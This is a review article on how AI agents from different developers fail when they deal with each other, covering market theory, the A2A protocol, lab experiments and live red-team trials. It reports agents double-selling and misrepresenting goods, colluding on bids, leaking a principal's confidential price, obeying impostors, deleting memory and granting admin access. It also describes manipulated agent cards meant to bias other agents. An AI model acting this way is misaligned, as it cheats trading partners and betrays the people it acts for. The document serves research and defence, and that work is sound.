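# Failures of interaction between AI agents from different developers

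## What theory predicts when unrelated agents deal with one another

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and instructions that takes actions for someone, such as sending messages or making purchases. Increasingly, the other party to a deal is also an agent, often built by a different company. For example, the owner of a design studio might tell a shopping agent to find a refurbished monitor. The shopping agent finds a refurbishing firm, whose sales agent offers one for $85. The two agents exchange a few messages, the shopping agent pays, and the firm either ships the monitor or fails to.

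The studio owner and the firm are the principals, the people or organisations the agents act for. The developers are the companies that built the agents or their underlying models. In this sale, competing companies built the shopping agent and the sales agent, and neither company is a party to the deal. If the sales agent could offer monitors without anyone having to vet it first, the two agents met in an open ecosystem, a setting that agents can enter without one operator having vetted or built them all.

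Agents may serve different principals, come from different developers, or meet in a system open to newcomers, and each of these conditions can hold without the others. A marketplace may run the buyer's and the seller's agents on the same model, even though they serve different principals. A factory may connect scheduling agents from two developers, both working for the factory. Most of the theory below concerns principals with different interests. Having different developers mainly affects whether agents share conventions, and open entry mainly affects how reliably they can be identified.

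### How two agents meet over A2A

The shopping agent can find the sales agent and send it a request through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google released in April 2025. The refurbishing firm publishes an agent card, a public file that describes its agent's identity, skills and address, normally at a fixed path on the firm's web domain. The shopping agent fetches the card from that path, from a catalogue, or from an address that someone configured in advance. Its model reads the card's free text to decide whether to use the sales agent. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that no human reviews this step. The shopping agent then sends a message, and the sales agent usually opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and status, and eventually returns a result. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for builders, lists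 the other agent's tools, memory, model and internal plan among the things the protocol does not expose.

Much of the security is optional. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires encrypted connections in production and requires a server to authenticate each request against its declared requirements, but the server may declare none. Firms may also choose whether to sign their cards cryptographically. A signature ties the card to a key and shows that nobody has altered the text since it was signed. Ghumare notes in the second part of the guide that whether to do business with the organisation behind the key is a separate decision, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues add that a correctly signed card can still contain deceptive claims about what the agent does.

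Ghumare notes that the protocol also lacks a standard registry of agents and a shared meaning for skills. Payment runs through separate systems. The protocol offers little help to a disappointed buyer. A task can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, but none of these states marks a dispute, and a task that has ended accepts no further messages. A studio owner left without a monitor would have to open a new task, which the firm's agent might not accept.

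### Mismatched conventions

Suppose that both principals are honest and want the sale. Their agents can still fail if they interpret the same messages differently. They might disagree about whether $85 includes shipping, or whether "accepted" binds the studio or only expresses interest. Suppose there are k workable conventions, all equally likely, and no protocol settles which one applies. Whichever convention the shopping agent picks, the sales agent matches it with probability 1/k, so they mismatch with probability 1 − 1/k, which is 50% with two conventions and 80% with five. If a courier's agent must also share the convention, all three match with probability 1/k².

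Two agents that each pick between two conventions at random, with equal odds, mismatch 50% of the time. Real agents have habits that can lower or raise that rate. Developers who train on similar material may produce agents with similar habits. If 90% of agents use one convention and 10% use the other, two agents drawn at random mismatch 18% of the time. But developers may also build in opposite habits, and then their agents are almost certain to mismatch.

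*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of the field, includes a small demonstration of this. The researchers gave extra training to two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. One copy learned the American rule of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. Both copies came from one developer and shared a goal, so the study varied only their training, not their developers or principals.

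A protocol helps partly by exposing mismatches that would otherwise go unnoticed. For example, an A2A client that uses version 0.3 gets an explicit error when it contacts an agent that supports only version 1.0. When an agent misreads "accepted", however, the result is a wrong order with no error.

### Trust and the market for lemons

Now let the conventions match, but let the seller be free to cheat. The monitor is worth $100 to the studio and costs the firm $70 to refurbish and ship. At a price of $85, each side gains $15 from an honest sale. If the monitor never arrives, the studio loses the whole $85. Writing p for the probability of delivery, the studio should buy only if

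15p ≥ 85(1 − p),

which gives p ≥ 0.85. A seller who delivers four times out of five is not good enough. The bar is this high because the buyer's gain is small next to the price, as it is in most ordinary trade.

The studio also has to know p for this particular seller, and often it knows at most the average across all sellers. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what can follow in the market for used cars. Suppose that 60% of monitor sellers deliver and buyers cannot tell which ones. A purchase is then worth $60 on average, so no buyer should pay more than that, and an honest seller with costs of $70 cannot accept it. The honest sellers leave, buyers realize that only cheats remain, and the market closes even though most sellers were honest at the start. The same happens whenever fewer than 70% of sellers are honest. Between 70% and 85%, a sale is still possible, but only at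 a price under $85, so honest sellers earn less because of the cheats.

Akerlof showed that a market can fail without outright cheating. In one version of his model, cars range evenly in quality from worthless upwards, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But at any price P, only owners who value their car at less than P will sell. The average car on offer is then worth at most P/2 to its owner and 3P/4 to a buyer, who cannot tell good cars from bad. Since this is less than P whatever the price, nobody trades.

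Much of economics since has gone into explaining how markets cope with the lemons problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background paper for the economics prize that Akerlof shared, describes how economists used models of this kind to explain many institutions, especially types of contract. Warranties and independent inspections make sense as answers to the problem, but an agent card on its own does not, because the seller writes it.

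### Recourse

Recourse is a way for a harmed party to obtain correction, reversal or compensation. If the studio can recover 80% of the price, a $68 refund cuts its loss from $85 to $17. The condition then becomes 15p ≥ 17(1 − p), or p ≥ 17/32, about 53%.

If a pool of sellers delivers 75% of the time, which is between the two thresholds, the studio loses an average of $10 per purchase without recourse and should refuse to buy. With recourse, it gains an average of $7. When the studio refuses, honest sellers in the pool also lose sales, each of which would have created $30 of value.

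A refund reduces the seller's gain from cheating only if the seller pays for it. In that case, cheating brings in $17 instead of $85, barely more than the $15 from an honest sale. If an insurer or a marketplace pays, the buyer is just as safe, but the cheating seller keeps the full $85. Refunds also let buyers commit fraud by claiming that a monitor never arrived when it did. A refund system therefore needs a way to establish what happened and, if the seller is to pay, a way to find the seller.

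### Reputation and disposable names

Where no court or marketplace steps in, the prospect of future business can keep a seller honest. Suppose the firm can make one sale per period. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a dollar next period is worth today, allowing for the chance that the business dries up. Honest trade is then worth 15 + 15δ + 15δ² and so on, which sums to 15/(1 − δ). Cheating brings in $85 once, with nothing shipped, and nothing afterwards if every buyer hears about it. Honesty pays if

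15/(1 − δ) ≥ 85,

that is, if δ is at least about 0.82. A seller who expects to be gone in a few months will not meet that condition. Recourse helps here too: with the refund coming from the seller, the prize for cheating is $17, and δ need only reach about 0.12.

This calculation assumes that the firm keeps its name. If it can return under a new name for free, and buyers treat newcomers like anyone else, it can collect $85 every period, so cheating earns more than honesty at every value of δ.

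Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that traders can sustain cooperation even when cheats can return under new names, if established traders treat newcomers badly until they have built up a record. In a model with many randomly matched players who occasionally make mistakes, they proved that no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, because they look exactly like returning cheats. Entry fees are an alternative, but they shut out people with little to gain from trading. In the monitor example, a cheat gains an extra $70 today and has to buy a new name next period, so the name must cost at least $70/δ to deter cheating. At δ = 0.9 that is about $78, more than the profit on five honest sales. An agent card normally sits on a web domain, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe domain registration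 as inexpensive, which suggests that a new identity on A2A costs much less than $78.

A cheat can also use many names at once. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's computing resources. A seller can use false identities to inflate its ratings. If only ten of its 20 real buyers received their monitor, adding 47 invented buyers who all report success raises its apparent delivery rate from 50% to 57 out of 67, just above the studio's threshold of 85%. Running 47 copies of a piece of software takes much less work than inventing 47 human customers.

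### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a shared objective. The misread "accepted" is nearly a pure case, since both principals wanted the sale.

Conflict arises between agents whose objectives partly diverge, and the term covers any outcome that could be better for one party without being worse for another. This is broader than the everyday meaning, so the studio's refusal to buy from an honest seller counts as conflict even though nobody has quarrelled. A seller's failure to deliver fits the definition less well, because the seller ends up better off than in an honest sale.

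Collusion is cooperation that is unwanted, usually because it harms a third party. For example, two refurbishers' sales agents might both hold their price at $95. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations as evidence that software can drift into collusion. Adaptive pricing algorithms there raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and those algorithms were much simpler than today's agents. Lasting names and repeated dealings, which are remedies for cheating, can also help sustain collusion. They keep a seller honest because buyers can punish cheating later, but they also let sellers punish a rival who undercuts an agreed price.

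Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors behind the three failures, each of which may contribute to more than one failure: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or capabilities that a group has but its members lack), and security. Information asymmetries and commitment problems are the most directly relevant to a purchase between strangers.

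Hammond and colleagues treat information as a strategic asset, which a self-interested party has reason to guard. Private information can block a deal even when both sides would prefer openness. The owner of a good car would gladly reveal its condition, but the buyer cannot take the owner's word for it. Bargaining can fail for a similar reason. Suppose the studio knows that the firm will deliver but not whether its cost is $70 or $90, thinks the two equally likely, and makes one final offer. An offer of $90 always succeeds and leaves the studio $10. An offer of $70 succeeds half the time and leaves $30, for an average of $15. The studio therefore offers $70, and half the time a sale that would have created $10 of value falls through, even though both sides behaved sensibly. Hammond and colleagues conclude that more capable AI may not remove such failures by default, because they come from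 incentives rather than a lack of ability.

Hammond and colleagues describe a commitment as something that binds a party to a course of action by making it impossible or disadvantageous to back out. It is credible when others believe the party will follow through. Credible commitment is harder for AI agents because whoever deploys them can run them from anywhere and easily create or delete them. But agents also have an unusual advantage, because one could in principle read another's code, or run a copy of it to see what it does, before agreeing to anything. This has yet to find practical use. Credible commitments can also do harm. For example, a ransomware gang that can credibly promise to restore its victims' files will collect more ransoms. Partly for that reason, Hammond and colleagues also look to shared rules and institutions, including unique identifiers for agents, on which reputation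 systems could rest. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) class such identifiers as agent infrastructure, the technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact with others.

### What talking can and cannot repair

One might object that much of the theory doesn't apply to agents built on language models, because they can talk to each other. The shopping agent can ask whether $85 includes shipping before it pays.

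The objection is largely right for mismatched conventions. If the agents share the same preferences, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, and as Hammond and colleagues observe, none has a reason to lie. Talk still fails when there is no time for it, as with the ambulance. It also fails when neither agent notices that there is anything to settle. If each thinks "accepted" has one obvious meaning, neither will ask what the other means by it. The agents must also connect the same words to the same actions, which is harder when they have different tools.

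There is some experimental support for the optimistic view. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) gave agents private valuations and let them bargain in plain language. The agents reached agreement in about 97% of runs with one model and 93.3% with another, and a structured protocol raised both to 100%. Each condition had 30 runs, so the difference between the two models is about one negotiation, which is too small to show that one is better. The study varied the principals' interests within each deal and the model between sets of runs.

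Agents can reach a deal more easily than they can ensure it is efficient and honest, and Albayaydh and Zhao stress that A2A guarantees neither. They also ran an auction whose rules made truthful bidding the best strategy. One model bid its exact valuation every time, while the other did so in only 3.3% of runs, although it usually came close and the item still went to the right bidder.

Talk does little to prevent the remaining failures, because a dishonest seller can say "We always deliver" or "our costs are $90" as easily as an honest one. Anyone using a new name can also make up a history for it. Agents can agree on refund terms in one sentence, but enforcing them requires someone outside the conversation who can find the seller and move the money.

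If sellers can show evidence that buyers can check, such as a courier's record of past deliveries, the most reliable sellers have a reason to show it. The next most reliable then have to do the same, or buyers will lump them in with the rest, and this continues until buyers can identify the worst sellers because they show nothing. Economists call this unravelling, and it can solve the lemons problem without a regulator. But it requires the buyer's side to check the records, and Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, found no agent that checked another's factual claims on its own initiative.

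## What controlled experiments have found

In the driving demonstration by Hammond and colleagues, differences in training were enough to make agents fail at a goal they shared. In later experiments, agents with shared goals could talk at length, but this did not fully solve the problem.

*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested pairs of models on solving a maze together. OpenAI's o3 did worse with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini than with a copy of itself, although o3 could veto any bad move. The mixed pair scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. Imitation may partly explain the difference. In one exchange that GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its way of describing the maze, so the two moved towards sharing the weaker model's convention.

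Both of those models come from OpenAI. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) offers some evidence that mixed pairs in general fail in much the same ways as pairs of identical models. It describes a formula that predicts a pair's coordination losses from the structure of its conversation. The formula was fitted only to identical pairs, but it explained 41% of the variation among mixed pairs, close to its accuracy on identical ones. This does not show that mixed pairs fail equally often.

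### Agents with private files and different principals

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested agents with separate principals rather than shared goals. They put each agent in a sealed container with its own documents, tools and credentials, and let it reach the others only by message. In their 488 scenarios, lawyers assemble a joint memo, security teams investigate a break-in that one member has orders to cover up, and buyers and sellers negotiate contracts. Each agent combined a model with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. The harnesses were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, which ran a Grok model from xAI.

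Shekkizhar and colleagues sorted 20 kinds of failure from more than 2,500 runs into four categories. They claim that certain failures occur but make no claim about how often. Some runs included agents from different developers. In one, a Claude agent filed an answer that relied on a Codex agent's web research. But Anthropic's models always ran in Anthropic's harness, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of the model from those of the harness.

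Failures of discovery and delegation happen when an agent does not find out what another can do, or does not pass it the work. In one run, the only agent with web access tried its built-in tool twice, and the sandbox blocked both calls. The agent told its colleague that it had no access and never tried the command line, which worked for another agent in the same position. Agents tended to contact others when the task named the documents those others held, but a directory of available agents was often not enough to prompt contact. This suggests that agent cards may not be enough either, since they work much like directory entries.

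Failures of grounding and consistency come from one agent being wrong about what the other has, or from records that should agree but don't. In one run, a Claude agent wrote in a zoning report that nobody had supplied the relevant ordinance. The only other agent had the text, but the Claude agent had never asked for it. The report still scored 0.91 out of 1.

In a failure of verification, an agent relies on a claim without checking it, or notices a contradiction and does nothing useful about it. One escrow agent held $428 from a disputed sale. The buyer and the seller gave it different tracking numbers, and the buyer reported that the carrier had delivered to the wrong address. The rules allowed a refund if the seller's destination postcode did not match the order. The seller's agent said the postcode matched, although the record it had filed showed otherwise. The escrow agent believed the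 claim and kept the money frozen. All three agents ran on the same OpenAI model, so differences between developers did not cause the failure.

The last category, conduct and fidelity, covers agents that act against their own principal's legitimate interests or break the rules of the market. In a lease negotiation, a seller's agent confirmed the agreed terms and attached its private analysis, including the $350,000 minimum it had been told not to reveal. This category also showed the clearest difference between developers. When prompts encouraged buyers in a car market to collude, Codex and Cursor agents agreed on who would bid, but two Claude agents refused, and one called it bid rigging. No model colluded without such a prompt.

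None of the agents ever checked another's factual claim against its source, probably in part because they could not open each other's files. They did sometimes redo calculations, and they checked reliably when the procedure required it. In one scenario, a release agent had to compare a rebuilt model's outputs with reference values. It rejected the first submission and approved the release only after later rounds matched exactly. Outcomes were similar whether agents sent messages over A2A or a direct relay.

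Agents can also complete a deal that is worse than one they could have reached. Of 175 valid agreements in the contract negotiations, 73 had matching paperwork but left joint gains unclaimed. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly enough to include such outcomes, even when no agent is dishonest.

### Bargaining between developers' models

In the most direct test of different developers' models against one another, Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply contract negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer can resell them for $60. The buyer does not know the exact demand but, unlike the seller, knows whether it is likely to be high (averaging 80 units) or low (averaging 40). They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail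 to agree.

Liang and Xu compared the agents' results with an equilibrium in which each side bargains as well as it can, given what it knows and what it can infer from the other's offers. In that equilibrium, the two sides would settle after 1.25 rounds on average. In the 2,160 negotiations of the core experiment, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average. Their contracts captured 95.4% of the possible profit, or 66.2% if profit shrinks with each round, as the prompts said it would. Liang and Xu treat the lower figure as a stress test because a round between agents takes seconds.

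Another 1,440 negotiations paired the three companies' flagship models with one another, and every one ended in agreement. Every agent received the same rules and the same format for offers, so differences between developers were unlikely to prevent a deal. The experiment provides much more evidence about how agents divide gains than about mismatched conventions.

The split of the gains depended heavily on which company's model bought and which sold. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max sold to Google's Gemini-3-Pro, the buyer took 79.0% of the gains. When Gemini sold to Qwen, the buyer took 61.2%. The buyer's share would have been the same in both cases if the two models bargained equally well, but it differed by 17.8 percentage points. That difference is worth roughly $385 on a high-demand contract, which can create about $2,160 of profit. The difference was 11.3 points between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and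 Gemini, and 7.3 points between GPT-5.2 and Qwen.

Gemini split the gains almost evenly with a copy of itself but did better than either rival when it faced them. Testing it only against its copy would not have revealed this advantage, so a firm that tests its sales agent only in-house could badly misjudge how it will do against another company's buyer. The stated cost of delay affected the split even more than the choice of developer did, moving it by about 35 points in these cross-company negotiations.

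Some agents accepted contracts that lost money, although their prompts told them not to. When models bargained with copies of themselves, this happened in 19.2% of negotiations in the weakest tier, 0.6% in the middle tier and none among the flagships. Two old models that do not reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for most of these cases. The third model in the weakest tier does reason, and its rate was 2.9%. When flagships bargained with other companies' models, three of the 1,440 deals lost money for one side, and Qwen was the seller in all three.

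When Liang and Xu removed free text and allowed only numerical offers, agreement fell only slightly, to 96.4%, and results still differed between companies. Albayaydh and Zhao found that agreement rose slightly under a structured protocol, so the two studies don't support a general rule about whether structure helps.

### Double-selling in a simulated marketplace

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace where strangers negotiate, trade and rate one another. They set up three markets of 100 agents, each market running on one model, and let the agents trade for 30 simulated days. They then copied each market, put a model under test in control of the same 20 traders, and ran the copy for another week. Those 20 traders had either ordinary instructions, sales targets with deadlines, or orders to exploit other traders. Testing five models with each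 set of instructions in each market took 45 runs. In 18 of them, OpenAI models traded alongside a DeepSeek model, but the study did not isolate the effect of mixing developers.

The platform does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so an agent can promise the same item twice. One GPT-5.5 seller promised its only Galaxy tablet to a buyer for $27 and then offered it to a backup buyer, who accepted. The seller described the potential double sale as "problematic" in its recorded reasoning but confirmed its side of both deals.

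All five models made such double promises under ordinary instructions, 71 times in total. Under deadline pressure the number rose to 107, although agents were still instructed to use only inventory they owned. More trading explains some of the increase, but the rate also rose, from about 8 to about 10 double promises per 100 deals in which a tested agent was the seller. The platform's design also contributed. Sellers could see their existing commitments, but no field marked an item as already promised or sold. A marketplace that reserved items automatically would prevent many of these double promises.

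Orders to exploit others had a larger effect. Among deals with a tested seller, the share that ended in a completed sale of an unavailable or overstated item rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. Without such orders, most of these sales involved selling the same unit more than once rather than lying about its condition. The effect varied widely by model, with the rate rising from 13.9% to 55.5% for GPT-5.4 but only from 13.1% to 16.2% for the newer GPT-5.5.

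Exploitation appeared to be profitable. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly through sales of items that the sellers had never held. Buyers could inspect goods at a meeting, but the inspection tool normally returned the quality stored with the listing, not the state of a real item, so it could hardly expose a seller who didn't have the item.

Wang and colleagues recalculated the results, assuming that any buyer who had inspected before confirming would always discover a missing or overstated item and refuse it. Earnings were $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under exploitative ones, a difference much smaller than the random variation in the results. This fits the theory that cheating stops being profitable when the buyer can withhold the money.

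But the recalculation uses old trades, in which no agent faced a working inspection. Shipped goods have no inspection step, so a seller who knew that inspections worked might have insisted on shipping. Wang and colleagues also disregarded implausibly high purchase costs, and without that rule neither the original increase in earnings nor the recalculated one is distinguishable from zero.

### Real goods and early offers

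In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings on the office messaging system. The agents had no fixed negotiation protocol and did not consult the employees once trading began. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. The agents represented different people but came from one developer, and a seller who failed to deliver would have had to face the buyer at work.

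All the agents in the real market ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals nobody carried out, and in two of them each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. Participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is balanced. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who cannot see that their agent puts them at a disadvantage are unlikely to complain or switch agents.

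*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft simulation in which customers' agents placed orders with invented restaurants and contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses at a time. Every model was severely biased towards the first proposal it received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous to a business as offering better quality. A business in such a market would also gain more by responding quickly than by charging less.

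Customers often benefited less when there were more search results. When the number of results rose from three to 100, the benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contact poorly suited businesses and then accept an early, bad offer. They compared models from several developers, all since superseded, and whether current models share the bias toward early offers is an open question.

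### What the simulations leave out

| Study | Different principals? | Different developers? | Open to newcomers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues, driving | No, shared goal | No, only different training | No |
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | Yes | Mixed in some runs | No |
| Liang and Xu | Yes | Mixed in 1,440 negotiations | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Mixed in 18 of 45 runs | No |
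| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
| Bansal and colleagues | Yes | Several compared | No |

The biggest gap is in the last column. New agents joined the team in one set of scenarios by Shekkizhar and colleagues, but the researchers had built those agents. None of these experiments let a cheating agent leave and return under a new name, or let one person enter with 50 agents, so they don't test the theory about identities that are easy to create. BazaarBench's week of trading is also a short time for a bad reputation to hurt a seller.

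Simulations can understate some risks and overstate others. Simulated principals lose no money and file no complaints, and simulated fraudsters do only what their prompt suggests, while a real fraudster could try thousands of approaches and keep whatever worked. On the other hand, Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules and cost checks that surround commercial negotiating systems. Even a simple profit check could catch most of the loss-making contracts that their weakest models accepted.

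### Does the more capable agent win?

Project Deal suggests that the stronger model gets the better deal, whether it is buying or selling. Liang and Xu found the same among OpenAI's models. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-mini got 35.2% of the gains, and when they swapped roles, GPT-5.2 got 52.3% as the buyer.

Liang and Xu go further than their evidence when they conclude that a developer's bargaining style can override capability in negotiations between different companies' models. They base this on Qwen3-Max, which did very badly as a seller despite being its company's top model, or flagship. But the cross-company negotiations involved only flagships, so they didn't test whether a lower-tier model could beat a stronger one from another company. The three companies' flagships also need not be equally good, and Qwen3-Max may have been the worst negotiator of the three.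 However, it captured nearly all the available profit when it bargained with its own copy, so a general lack of ability is not an obvious explanation either.

BazaarBench offers a hint of the reversal that Liang and Xu describe. Under ordinary instructions and with the idealised inspection, OpenAI's models ranked in the expected order, with GPT-5.5 earning $31.50 a week, GPT-5.4 $21.95 and GPT-5.4-mini $18.94. DeepSeek-V4-Pro earned $7.17, less than OpenAI's small model. But earnings varied widely between traders, and Wang and colleagues did not set out to rank the models by capability. A proper test would pair strong and weak models from several companies in every combination, with each model taking both sides of the deal.

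## What has been observed in deployed systems

None of the experiments above were open to outsiders, but some deployed systems are. Researchers have measured these systems, attacked working agents in live trials, and documented individual incidents. Measurement can show how common something is among public systems. A live trial can show only that a failure is possible, and an incident report can show only that it has happened at least once.

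### Public agent cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million internet domains for A2A agent cards and found 310 valid ones, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The search could not find agents that companies list in private directories or whose addresses they give directly to partners, so it is weak evidence of how much companies use A2A with each other.

Two annotators read every card and, after settling ten disagreements, judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. One card's description contained a message to agents that its product "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tools. The criteria also covered boasts and unsupported performance figures, so some of the suspicious cards may be little more than advertising. The annotators judged only the text, so a seller that never delivers could still have a card rated benign.

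Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did not report how many cards declared an authentication method or carried a signature. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined a related technology, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools rather than to other agents. It found that 3,233 of 7,973 live servers (41%) required no authentication. The rate for agent cards could be higher or lower.

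In a smaller search, *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) focused on companies that offer software interfaces to developers. Lane got answers from 20,185 web hosts and found 65 providers with a card. Fifteen of these providers had put their card at an address that A2A abandoned in version 0.3, where a current client would not look. Lane judged that only ten of the 65 cards passed every structural check and that 41 had serious faults.

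The count of faulty cards is probably too high. Lane counted the presence of a "supportedInterfaces" field as a fault, along with missing "url" and "protocolVersion" fields. But Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list "supportedInterfaces" as a required field in version 1.0, and their list doesn't include the other two. Some of the 41 cards may therefore be correct. Other faults, such as a list where the standard calls for a structured object, don't depend on the version. The disagreement is also a small example of mismatched conventions, since Lane and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues drew different rules from the same standard.

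Even a conformant card may not point to an agent. At least two of Lane's ten pointed to MCP servers instead. Lane suspects that companies want a standard way to advertise what their software can do and have little interest in A2A itself.

### Checking cards automatically

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also built a checker that an agent could run before contacting an unfamiliar agent. It confirms that the card has the required fields, applies fixed rules to the text and links, and uses a separate language model to judge whether the card is trustworthy. That model has no tools, so a card that manipulates it can only make it give a wrong verdict.

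To test the language model's part, the researchers took 60 benign cards from their search and made ten manipulated versions of each. Some were designed to bias an agent's choice, some misdescribed what the seller's agent could do, and others were designed to evade checks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the manipulated cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%). In a second test, on 260 invented cards, nine models caught between 25.8% (Mistral Nemo, a small open model) and 92.3% (GPT-5.5) of the manipulated ones.

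The checker did less well on the 310 real cards, where honest sellers greatly outnumbered suspect ones. GPT-5.5 flagged 39 cards, 25 of which the annotators had judged suspicious or malicious and 14 benign, and it missed three suspect cards. Claude Opus 4.8 missed only one but flagged 73 benign cards, so a shopping agent that relied on it would turn away about a quarter of the honest sellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrongly flagged only two cards but missed five.

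The tests also did not account for the possibility that a real attacker could keep rewriting a card until it passed. They did not measure whether the manipulated cards would have fooled a working agent, so they don't show how much harm the checker would prevent.

### Two weeks of attacks on working agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email, chat, file storage and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks and were encouraged to try to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people can install on their own machines. Four used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and shared one chat server. The other two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Because agents on the same server always used the same model, the trial is not evidence about how different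 developers' agents interact. It is much more informative about whether an agent can tell whom to obey.

The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests did not look harmful. When a researcher claimed to be in a hurry, one agent provided a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number that the researchers had planted in an email, but disclosed it when asked for the whole message.

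Mistaken identity did more damage when a researcher adopted the display name of an agent's owner and tried to give the agent orders. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID belonged to someone else. In a new private channel, it had no record of that conversation and accepted the impostor as its owner. It then deleted its own memory files and gave the impostor administrative access. Giving the agent its owner's permanent ID could have helped, but Shapira and colleagues note that this gets harder when an agent works across several platforms, which may not share a stable identifier.

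Unsafe practices could also pass between agents. One researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a set of written rules that the researcher could still edit, and later added harmful ones. The agent tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the chat server. It also sent the rules to a second agent and explained them, without being told to. There is no record in this case of the second agent acting on the rules.

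Contact between agents also helped at times. A researcher separately asked the two Claude agents to move a file, and one complied while the other refused. When the agents later discussed the requests, the one that had refused warned that the researcher was probing both of them, and the other decided to stop complying. However, these two agents had the same owner, so they had little reason to doubt each other's warnings.

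Shapira and colleagues describe five cases in which agents held firm or became more careful. In one, an agent refused to pass hidden instructions to other agents, even when the researcher disguised them or claimed special authority. Agents also refused to forge an email's sender and to tamper with stored messages. In another case, a researcher wrote to two Claude agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the story, but they checked it by contacting the account that had supposedly been stolen. Each then took the other's agreement as confirmation, although both had relied on the same account.

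These observations do not give a failure rate, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not record every attempt that failed. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and a real attacker would also make repeated attempts. Models released since then may resist some of these approaches better.

The trial also led to an unplanned encounter with an agent from outside the laboratory. One of the Kimi agents had tried to delete an email containing a researcher's made-up password, and then wrote about it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The outside agent added the Kimi agent to a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The accusation was wrong, because the researcher had volunteered the password and asked for the deletion. In an open ecosystem, an agent's reputation may depend on similar judgements by agents with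 incomplete information.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026, and only agents are supposed to post there. Many people's agents meet on it, which makes it the largest open setting researchers have studied. Owners can choose which model their agent uses, so agents from different developers probably meet there too, but the findings below do not compare developers.

Moltbook provides some of the evidence on easily created identities that the controlled experiments lacked. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a security investigation which found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed, an average of 88 each. Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, often within a second of one another, and that their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. As Douceur's theory predicts, a few operators could pass as many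 participants until a central authority stopped them.

It is often unclear whether an agent or a human is behind a post on Moltbook. A security flaw let humans post as any agent, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who bypassed the platform's checks on agents to run large spam campaigns. Li tried to separate agents acting alone from those that humans were prompting. Agents normally wake on a schedule, so regular posting suggests that no human is prompting them. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough for Li to class them as autonomous, and 54.8% posted so irregularly that Li inferred human influence. The rest were unclear. Li also traced six widely publicised episodes, including one in which agents founded a religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

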